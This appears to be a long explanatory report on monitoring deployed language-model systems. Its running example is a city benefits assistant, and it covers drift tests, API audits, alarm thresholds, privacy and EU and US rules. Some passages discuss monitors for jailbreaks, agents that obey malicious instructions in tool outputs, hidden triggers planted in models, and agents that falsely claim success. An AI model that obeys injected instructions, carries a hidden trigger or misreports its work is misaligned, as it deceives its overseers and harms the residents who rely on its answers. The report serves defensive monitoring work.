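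For each prompt, a scoring program gives the original model's answer a score $b$ and the current model's answer a score $b'$, both between 0 and 1. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the earlier scores, learns to give high values to scores typical of the original model and low values to scores typical of the current one. A bettor's wealth $W$ then grows or shrinks:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

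As in the earlier betting test, the wealth starts at 1 and the alarm threshold is 20. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how much change the tester accepts. Real differences vary from prompt to prompt, but if $\phi$ gave 0.10 for the original answer and −0.05 for the current one every time, the wealth would grow by 15% per prompt and pass 20 after 22 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would grow by about 9% per prompt and the alarm would take 34 prompts.

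Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models in stages and looked for a rise in toxicity. For Llama 3, the test detected even the version closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts per run. When the model had not changed, fewer than 5% of runs raised an alarm.

To choose a tolerance, they measured how far the scores moved under a change that a deployer would accept. In a translation test, they set it to the change caused by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. When they then replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23, a model built for many languages, the test raised an alarm within 100 prompts in nearly every run. Aya-23 translates better than Llama 3, so someone still has to check whether an alarm reflects an improvement or a decline.

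The toxicity results also show why a deployer should check behaviour that an update wasn't meant to change. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, and average toxicity rose each time. The most toxic version was fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a version that other developers had deliberately trained to refuse less.

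The method detects changes only in what the scoring program measures. It might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, but only with a program that scored flattery. Richter and colleagues also warn that the method isn't designed for behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

### Using token probabilities

An auditor who can run a trusted copy of a model can use its token probabilities to test whether a service runs the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with the trusted copy and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, but if it runs a different one, its answers may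 cluster at the low-probability end.

This work also considers a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper substitute. Such mixing is very effective against Gao and colleagues' statistic. If a provider sends a share $q$ of requests to the substitute, chosen at random, then

$$\text{MMD}_{\text{mixed}} = q^2 \times \text{MMD}_{\text{full}}$$

If one request in ten goes to the substitute model, the statistic is one hundredth of its value after a complete swap. Routing requests between models without intent to deceive also shrinks the statistic in this way.

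*DiFR* (2025) has the provider and the auditor share a seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. The auditor can then repeat those choices on the trusted copy and compare the two answers directly, instead of testing whether they could plausibly come from the same distribution. The benefits office can't use any of these methods because it has neither a trusted copy of the supplier's model nor the model's probabilities.

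### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse while the model names stayed the same. Anthropic described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's main fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts |
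| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 or 26 | September 4 to 12 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable token |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The fault was much rarer on Google's cloud service, where it affected less than 0.0004% of requests to the same model.

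The fault in token selection was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending partly on which other operations the computer had just run. A workaround had hidden the fault since December 2024, and it surfaced when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still pass. The company also acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Users had complained since early August, but their reports described different symptoms on different platforms and at first looked like the usual variation in feedback. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

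A daily benchmark could easily miss the first fault. Suppose answers to misrouted requests are wrong 30% of the time and all others 8%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, accuracy would drop by less than 0.2 percentage points, and a daily test of 100 questions would have a 45% chance of sending no questions to a wrong server. Gao and colleagues' statistic would do no better, since it would shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its value for a full swap. Even in the worst hour, accuracy would have dropped by only 3.5 points.

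The corrupted output was much easier to detect with the right check. A program can scan every answer the service gives to English questions for Thai letters, and a single bad answer is enough to reveal the fault. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the software, but it gives no figures for how well they do. The company said it would run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Those tests can detect routing errors, which a test on a separate, healthy copy of the model would miss.

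## Turning signals into decisions

Suppose 50 of the benefits assistant's 10,000 daily conversations are real failures outside the tested domain. The city's detector has a recall of 45% and a false positive rate of 1%, close to the published average for MOOD's combined monitor. It would flag about 22 of the 50 failures and about 100 of the 9,950 harmless conversations, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

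With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for the share of conversations that are failures,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

which here is 18%. If failures are ten times rarer, at five a day, the detector catches about two of them and still flags 100 harmless conversations. Precision drops to 2%, and a caseworker has to read about 45 conversations to find one real failure. The detector works exactly as well as before. To get back to 18%, it would need a false positive rate of 0.1% with no loss of recall.

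Published precision figures often come from tests in which failures are common. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor that flags runs in which an agent stops before finishing its task and reports no error. The agent failed in 87% of their test runs, and about 98% of the monitor's flags were right. They calculate that this share would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% failed.

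High recall doesn't help much if false alarms rise with it. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot false references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were false, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the false references, but fewer than 3% of their flags would be right at that rate, so they must also have flagged more than half of the genuine references.

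*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. The detector flagged harmless cases more often when they were hard to tell from attacks, so its precision also depends on how common such cases are in the traffic.

When failures are very rare, a deployer may be unable to measure a monitor's precision. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that ran on a live agent system for 12 days and never raised an alarm, so its precision was undefined (zero divided by zero).

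### Choosing a threshold

A looser threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms, so the city has to assign a dollar cost to each. Suppose a missed failure costs $200 on average, reading a flagged conversation costs $2, and a caseworker who finds a failure can fix it. The table shows invented results for a day with 50 failures.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Conversations to read | Cost per day |
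|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0.3% | 45 | $7,090 |
| Medium | 45% | 1% | 122 | $5,744 |
| Loose | 70% | 8% | 831 | $4,662 |
| Very loose | 80% | 20% | 2,030 | $6,060 |

The loose threshold costs least. Moving to it from the medium threshold catches one more real failure for every 57 extra conversations read, and at these prices the extra reading is worthwhile if it catches more than one failure per 100 conversations. Moving from the loose threshold to the very loose one catches only one more per 240. With five failures a day instead of 50, the medium threshold becomes the cheapest, though only by a few dollars.

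However, reading 831 conversations at three minutes each takes almost 42 hours. If the city can spare one caseworker for six hours a day, it can read only 120, so it has to use roughly the medium threshold whatever the prices. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Staff can rank the conversations by score and read from the top until their time runs out. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that wrongly claim success. The top 10% of runs contained 72% of the false claims, and half of the runs in that 10% were false alarms, so about 7% of all runs contained false claims, a far higher share than the city's 0.5%.

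*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) applies the same kind of cost calculation to a system that drafts customer-service replies. It assumes that a missed error costs $50, a needless review costs $0.42, and 2% of drafts contain an error. It reports that the best threshold saves 99.1% of what errors would cost without a monitor. A monitor has to catch more than 99% of errors to save that much, so the city could use the same method but shouldn't expect savings that large.

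A system can also use two thresholds and send only the cases between them to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes how to choose both thresholds under a fixed review budget. To get the most decisions right, people should review the cases whose estimated probability is closest to 50%. That goal treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and the rule assumes that reviewers make none. A city that loses far more from a miss than from a needless handover should review cases with probabilities below 50%.

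Reviewers make mistakes, especially when most alarms are false. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers who get frequent alerts start to ignore or disable them. If a caseworker overlooks a third of the failures on the list, the city's effective recall falls from the detector's 45% to 30%.

### Why an old threshold stops holding

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed false positive rate. If a threshold flags $k$ of $n$ harmless examples, it is acceptable when

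$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate the deployer will tolerate. With 500 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most four. The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of examples, and only if the examples come from the same distribution as the live traffic.

Real traffic easily breaks that condition. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safeguards. They used 200 curated instructions to set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate. On messages from real users, one detector wrongly flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it monitored. Equally small samples of real messages gave better thresholds, so the small sample wasn't the main cause. The city has the same problem if it sets its threshold on questions typed by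 staff. If its false alarms rose by the same factor, they would go from 100 a day to between 230 and 540.

When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold using real messages, the false positive rate returned to about 5%. But on one model, the detector then caught an average of 57.0% of jailbreaks, down from 96.5% with the old threshold, which had also flagged nearly a quarter of harmless messages.

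A shift can make the threshold wrong even when the score still separates good cases from bad. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects hidden triggers planted in a model. Its average score for harmless text ranged from 0.68 on news summaries to 0.83 on mathematics problems, but text with a trigger averaged far below every kind of harmless text. A new threshold is enough in such a case. When Naagarajan and Streif made their agent's choices more random, the AUROC fell only from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference data, and it recovered to 0.814 with new data.

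### What a score needs before it can serve as an alarm

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) studied monitors that estimate risk from a model's activations. Gao argues that a tester has to settle eight points before treating a score as an alarm. The examples here are for an alarm about wrong appeal deadlines.

| Point | What the tester settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score predicts | The answer gives a wrong deadline |
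| Observability | What a monitor without activations may read | The conversation and the search log |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same | Two wordings of one question |
| Timing | When the monitor computes the score | Before the resident sees the answer |
| Unit | What one alarm applies to | A whole conversation |
| Comparator | Which simpler monitor to compare with | A text classifier |
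| Calibration | Which cases set the threshold, and by what rule | 300 harmless conversations from last month |
| Cost | What the monitor and its alarms use up | Computing time and three minutes of reading |

The evidence then supports one of three claims. The weakest is that the score ranks new cases well. A stronger claim is that activations improve on a good monitor that reads the same conversation. The strongest is "alarm-policy validity", which requires the tester to fix the threshold in advance and show on separate cases that it keeps false alarms within the limit and catches enough failures. Gao set the minimum at 80% of failures.

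Calibration also requires a minimum number of cases. If a tester sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, the chance that its true false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence,

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

which gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. Ten attempts at the same task count as one case. Leong set thresholds for safety classifiers from only 50 simulated streams, and the false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%, though Leong didn't test whether the small number caused the spread.

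Gao applied these requirements in four settings. The table shows the results for monitors that combined activations with text.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | A request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | The model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | An agent will obey a malicious instruction in a tool's output | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
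| ST-WebAgentBench | A browser agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

No setting produced a valid alarm policy. On AgentDojo, a version that averaged the activations had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, but at the 5% false-alarm limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms there produced 18.7% to 20.0%. A monitor that used only text did no better, which suggests that the calibration cases differed from the test cases. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for even the 10% limit.

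Activation monitors may still be useful. On Models Under Pressure, adding activations to text raised recall at the 5% limit from 38% to 64%, which an office with no monitor might be glad to have. Gao chose the 80% minimum, and both agent tests monitored a single model with 7 billion parameters. In AgentDojo, a whole case also counted as a false alarm if any of its ten attempts raised one, which is stricter than judging a single attempt. The results are a good reason not to choose a monitor by its AUROC alone.

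### Responses from mild to severe

How precise an alarm has to be depends on the response. If acting on a right alarm gains $g$ and acting on a wrong one loses $h$, the response is worthwhile when

$$\text{precision} > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) calculates that a monitor can be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy if an alarm triggers a mild response, in which the model rethinks one step of its reasoning. This is a best case, because it assumes the monitor identifies exactly which step is wrong.

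The city has six main options.

| Response | In the benefits office | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Store the score with the conversation | Almost none |
| Sample for review | A caseworker reads some flagged conversations the next day | Three minutes of staff time each |
| Ask the user | The assistant asks which benefit the resident means | A few seconds |
| Answer more cautiously | The assistant links to the official rule and gives no figure | A less useful answer |
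| Hand over to a person | A caseworker takes over the conversation | An hour's wait |
| Withdraw the feature | The city turns off photo uploads | Nobody can send a letter |

Next-day review is fast enough to correct a wrong appeal deadline, because staff can still phone a resident who has 30 days to appeal. It is too slow to stop an agent that is about to email a claimant's file to her landlord. Asking the user to clarify helps when the request is unclear, but it doesn't stop the assistant from applying the old earnings rule to clear questions.

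Suppose a needless handover costs $20 in waiting and staff time, and a justified one saves $200. Handing over every flagged conversation is then worthwhile if precision, the share of flagged conversations that need a handover, is above about 9%. The city could hand them all over at a precision of 18%, but should choose a milder response at 2%. Withdrawing a feature affects everyone who uses it, so staff should grade a sample of its answers first.

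An alarm can also trigger a second, slower check, which Schirmer and colleagues list among the possible responses. If that check confirms 80% of the real failures and 10% of the false alarms, the city's 122 flags drop to about 28, and 18 of those are correct. Precision rises to 64%, while overall recall falls to 36%. The gain is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes.

### From flagged cases to new tests

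In IBM's *GRAFITE*, the process starts when a user gives an answer a thumbs-down. A subject expert decides whether the complaint describes a real fault and looks for an existing issue with the same behaviour. If there is none, the expert opens one and writes tests that vary the problem, averaging between five and six per issue in the published example. The city can use the same procedure, but it can't rely on thumbs-down ratings alone, since a resident who gets a wrong deadline has no reason to complain until she misses it.

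Detector flags can supply some of the missing cases. Suppose one month's flags include a conversation with a fisherman paid by a share of the catch, and the assistant got his benefit wrong. Staff remove his personal details and turn the conversation into a test. One test is too few to measure how well the assistant handles irregular income, so staff write 50 questions on the subject, including some about taxi drivers and musicians, and record the correct answers. If the assistant gets 46 right, irregular income joins the tested domain with a score of 92% and a 95% interval of 81% to 97%. Unfamiliar questions that the assistant answered correctly are worth adding too. As with the original questions, staff should keep some of the new ones out of the tuning set.

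### Repairs that hide the problem

Suppose the city retrains the assistant on the fisherman's conversation and others like it, then adds them to the detector's reference data. The assistant now answers those questions correctly, and the alarms stop. A taxi driver may still get a wrong answer, but the detector no longer flags his question because it resembles the new reference data.

Something similar may have happened in a repair process that Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. In 100 separate episodes, they added new kinds of harmful content to a safety classifier's simulated traffic. After each alarm, they labelled a sample and updated a small program that corrects the classifier's mistakes. They accepted an update only if recall and wrongful blocking on 300 held-out items were no more than five points worse than before the shift.

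Updates passed this check within the labelling budget in 79 episodes, and the other 21 required fine-tuning the classifier itself. But only 44 of the 79 accepted updates raised recall on the held-out items, so updates often passed without measurable improvement. Sandoval and Topcu tried the fine-tuning on one episode. It raised the classifier's recall by 6.3 points, but in four of five runs the classifier blocked too much harmless content until they also refitted the correcting program.

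Sandoval and Topcu then ran five series of shifts, adding the new harmful content to the monitor's reference data after each accepted repair. Two series ended with harmful content that raised no alarm. In the longest series, more than half of the reference data had come from earlier attacks. Nobody labelled anything without an alarm, so the researchers couldn't confirm whether the missed shifts did any harm.

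Adding examples of one problem can also weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues gave a detector examples of a kind of jailbreak it had missed. With Llama 3, detection of that kind rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for 11 other kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the average for the other kinds fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted kind fell too.

The city should therefore rerun all its detector tests after every repair and keep a second detector with the original reference data. Even if alarms drop, it should treat a problem as solved only when wrong answers of that kind become rarer in a random sample that caseworkers mark.

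### When to repeat the whole baseline

Rerunning the stored questions can reveal a change in the model or the system, but not in what residents ask, because the stored questions stay the same.

If the supplier replaces the model or the city edits the assistant's instructions, any answer may change, so staff should repeat the whole baseline. If Spanish traffic rises, they need to test only in Spanish. After the new earnings law, staff have to correct the affected reference answers, then rerun those questions. If they then rewrite the assistant's instructions to fix the failures, they need to repeat the whole baseline, because the new wording may also change answers about rent.

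If a test for harmful shifts, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, raises an alarm and no single group of questions explains the rise in errors, it is reasonable to repeat the full profiling.

Asking all 2,400 questions once takes about 16 minutes at the speed assumed earlier, so the city can run them every night with automatic grading. Checking the grader against caseworkers' marks is slower, so the city can do that only when the model is new or a score changes by more than chance would explain. When the model changes, staff also have to reset any alarm threshold based on the old model's answers.

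## Who is able and who is obliged to monitor

The city's staff can review a flagged conversation only if someone has saved it and the law allows the staff to read it. The model's supplier, the city and an outside auditor each see a different part of what the assistant does.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supplier | Requests and answers on its own servers, and the model's internals | What the requests are for, and what people do with the answers |
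| The city | Its users, their purpose and its own test results | The weights, the training data and unannounced changes |
| An outside auditor | Answers to its own questions | Residents' conversations and the model's internals |
| The publisher of an open model | Its own copy | What everyone else does with theirs |

The supplier may receive a question about part-time earnings without knowing whether it comes from a claimant or a trainee caseworker. According to a 2024 index of company transparency that Rao and colleagues cite, developers don't know how people use their models unless the companies that build on them collect that information and pass it on. The supplier also doesn't have the city's 2,400 test questions, so it can't tell which requests fall outside the city's tested domain. But it has traffic from many customers. If a new kind of failure occurs once a week in each of 500 offices,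 it looks like bad luck to each office, but the supplier could find 500 cases a week.

The city can connect a conversation with its outcome. If a clerk rejects an appeal as late, staff can look up what the assistant told that resident about the deadline. But the city cannot see some use either. In workshops held by Rao and colleagues, participants worried about employees who have an approved AI tool but ask a chatbot some questions from a personal account. If a caseworker does this with a difficult claim, the city's logs contain no record of it.

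An outside auditor can measure accuracy on benefits questions through the same interface that customers use, but other audits need more access. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer cannot see every use or recall the copies. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so the uses developers cannot see involve capable models. But a city that runs an open model on its own computers is better able to monitor it, because the city can see both what the model is used for and its internals.

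### What privacy removes from view

Suppose the city deletes conversations after 30 days to protect residents' privacy. The assistant tells a resident she has 60 days to appeal when she has only 30. She appeals on day 45, learns she is too late, and complains. By then the conversation no longer exists, so staff can't confirm the mistake or turn it into a test. They could keep the 200 conversations that caseworkers mark each week, with personal details removed, but the chance that hers is among them is about one in 350.

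Removing names may not protect people. A question from a fisherman paid by a share of the catch could identify him in a small town. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activity might reveal something about its user even if its identifier doesn't. Tools such as Clio reduce this risk by reporting only on groups of conversations.

Under a *zero-retention contract*, the supplier processes each request but doesn't store the request or the answer afterwards. The supplier can still run a guard model during the conversation, but it can't search old conversations for a kind of failure it learns about later, or replay them on its next model. If hospitals and banks sign such contracts more often than other customers do, the supplier's evidence will under-represent the places where mistakes may do the most harm. The city can fill part of the gap by keeping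 its own logs, if privacy law allows.

Asking for consent can also distort the results. If 60% of residents let staff read their conversations, and the assistant is wrong in 6% of those conversations but 12% of the other residents' conversations, staff will measure an error rate of 6% when the true rate is 8.4%. Sharing the findings is even harder. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing.

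Organisations in the European Union that have a duty to monitor must still follow privacy law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, confirms this but adds a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias. Organisations may use sensitive data, such as health records, if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They may not share the data with other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A European city might use disability records to check whether its assistant serves disabled residents worse, but it couldn't send those records to the model's supplier to find out why.

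### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published as AI 800-4 in March 2026, is the most detailed official account of these problems. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. NIST puts total attendance at over 250, though the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Staff took notes instead of recording the discussions, and two reviewers sorted the statements by topic. The report catalogues what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it. The workshops are also now more than a year old.

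The catalogue has six categories of monitoring. The examples here are for the benefits office.

| Category | Question | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | More wrong answers about earnings |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | The search tool stops responding |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Residents misread the explanations |
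| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Someone uses it to forge letters |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | The city keeps logs for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Fewer eligible people claim benefits |

Use outside the tested domain has no category of its own. It fits best under functionality, where Rao and colleagues place drift, but forged letters belong under security. An organisation that assigns each category to a different team could therefore miss the connection between the two cases.

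Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become outdated, and how drift monitoring changes when people act quickly on what they find. For example, if the city fixes each problem within days, its error rate may stay level while residents' questions become steadily less like those in the original tests. Staff would need to track the questions as well as the errors to notice this change.

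Correct answers to check outputs against can also be hard to get. Rao and colleagues cite a paper that describes them as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. User feedback is a poor substitute. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

Even a correct alarm may not lead to any action. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The city could settle much of this before launch by naming who reads the daily flags and who is allowed to turn off photo uploads, including at weekends.

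The November 2026 review of production monitoring by Naveed and colleagues found a similar imbalance. The methods it covers mostly automate observing a system and detecting problems, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding.

The review also divides a system into five layers: preparing the data, running the model, coordinating an agent's steps, the computers that host the system, and the application people use. Most monitoring focuses on running the model, and no source covers the entire system, which makes the causes of problems hard to find. If the city's search tool retrieves an outdated page about appeals, a monitor that reads only the answers may detect more wrong deadlines without showing that the page caused them.

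### What the rules require

None of the main rules in the EU and the US explicitly requires anyone to detect use outside the tested domain.

| Rule | Applies to | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Start date unclear | Monitoring in general |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Published July 2025 | Monitoring of the most serious risks |
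| US change-control plans | Makers of medical devices who choose to file one | Final guidance December 2024 | Planned changes to a device |
| US work on performance in use | Nobody yet | Request for comments September 2025 | Questions about drift |

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for certain listed purposes in sensitive areas, such as employment, education or access to essential services, or if it is part of certain regulated products. A system that decides who qualifies for a benefit would be high-risk, while an assistant that only explains the rules probably would not. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, so a city that builds its own assistant can be a provider.

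Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. It doesn't require the provider to compare incoming requests with the test data. A provider could therefore track only overall accuracy and miss poor service to a smaller group, such as Spanish speakers.

Guidance could close that gap, but it will come late. The original text, still available in an unofficial copy titled *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems*, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2, 2026. The Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance, including a template, by September 2, 2027.

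The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late, according to its preamble. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for products. Sources differ on whether Article 72 was also postponed. The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in another chapter. The rest of the Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats monitoring and incident reporting as due since that day for one group of regulated products, including medical devices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes the obligations for high-risk systems as postponed and makes no exception for Article 72.

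The wording favours Digital Policy Alert's reading, but that reading leaves providers with little to check. Article 72 monitoring is meant to show that a system still meets the requirements in Section 2, which don't apply yet. A provider that starts keeping performance records now is safe under either reading.

A high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect is subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and the authorities that use it must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design has not changed.

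Providers often can't see inside the models they buy, so the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added breaches of this duty to the list of offences that can bring a fine. Suppliers of many free and open-source components are exempt, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

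A regulator can see more of some systems than any customer can. If one company makes both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the system. The office can order the company to give it access to the system and keep the data needed to check compliance. The city's assistant wouldn't fall under this rule, because the city buys its model from someone else.

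The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies that sign it commit to monitoring after release and to lighter evaluations at trigger points set in advance, such as after a period of time or when more users gain access. They must also update their report on a model if its use changes materially or if something undermines the validity of earlier evaluations. This requirement comes closest to recognising a tested domain, because it treats test results as valid only under certain conditions. But the chapter is about dangers such as help with biological weapons, so a model giving a wrong appeal deadline wouldn't trigger an update.

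The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets makers file a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes a maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time. A company whose program reads chest X-rays could, for example, retrain it on images from a new scanner. Such a plan governs deliberate changes in the system, which is $M$ in the accuracy formula given at the start. It doesn't by itself require the maker to notice a change in $P$, such as a hospital beginning to use the program on children.

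In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It asked how makers and hospitals find and manage drift, including how they detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs. These questions relate much more directly to detecting use outside the tested domain than the change-control plans do, but a request for comments does not require anyone to monitor devices.
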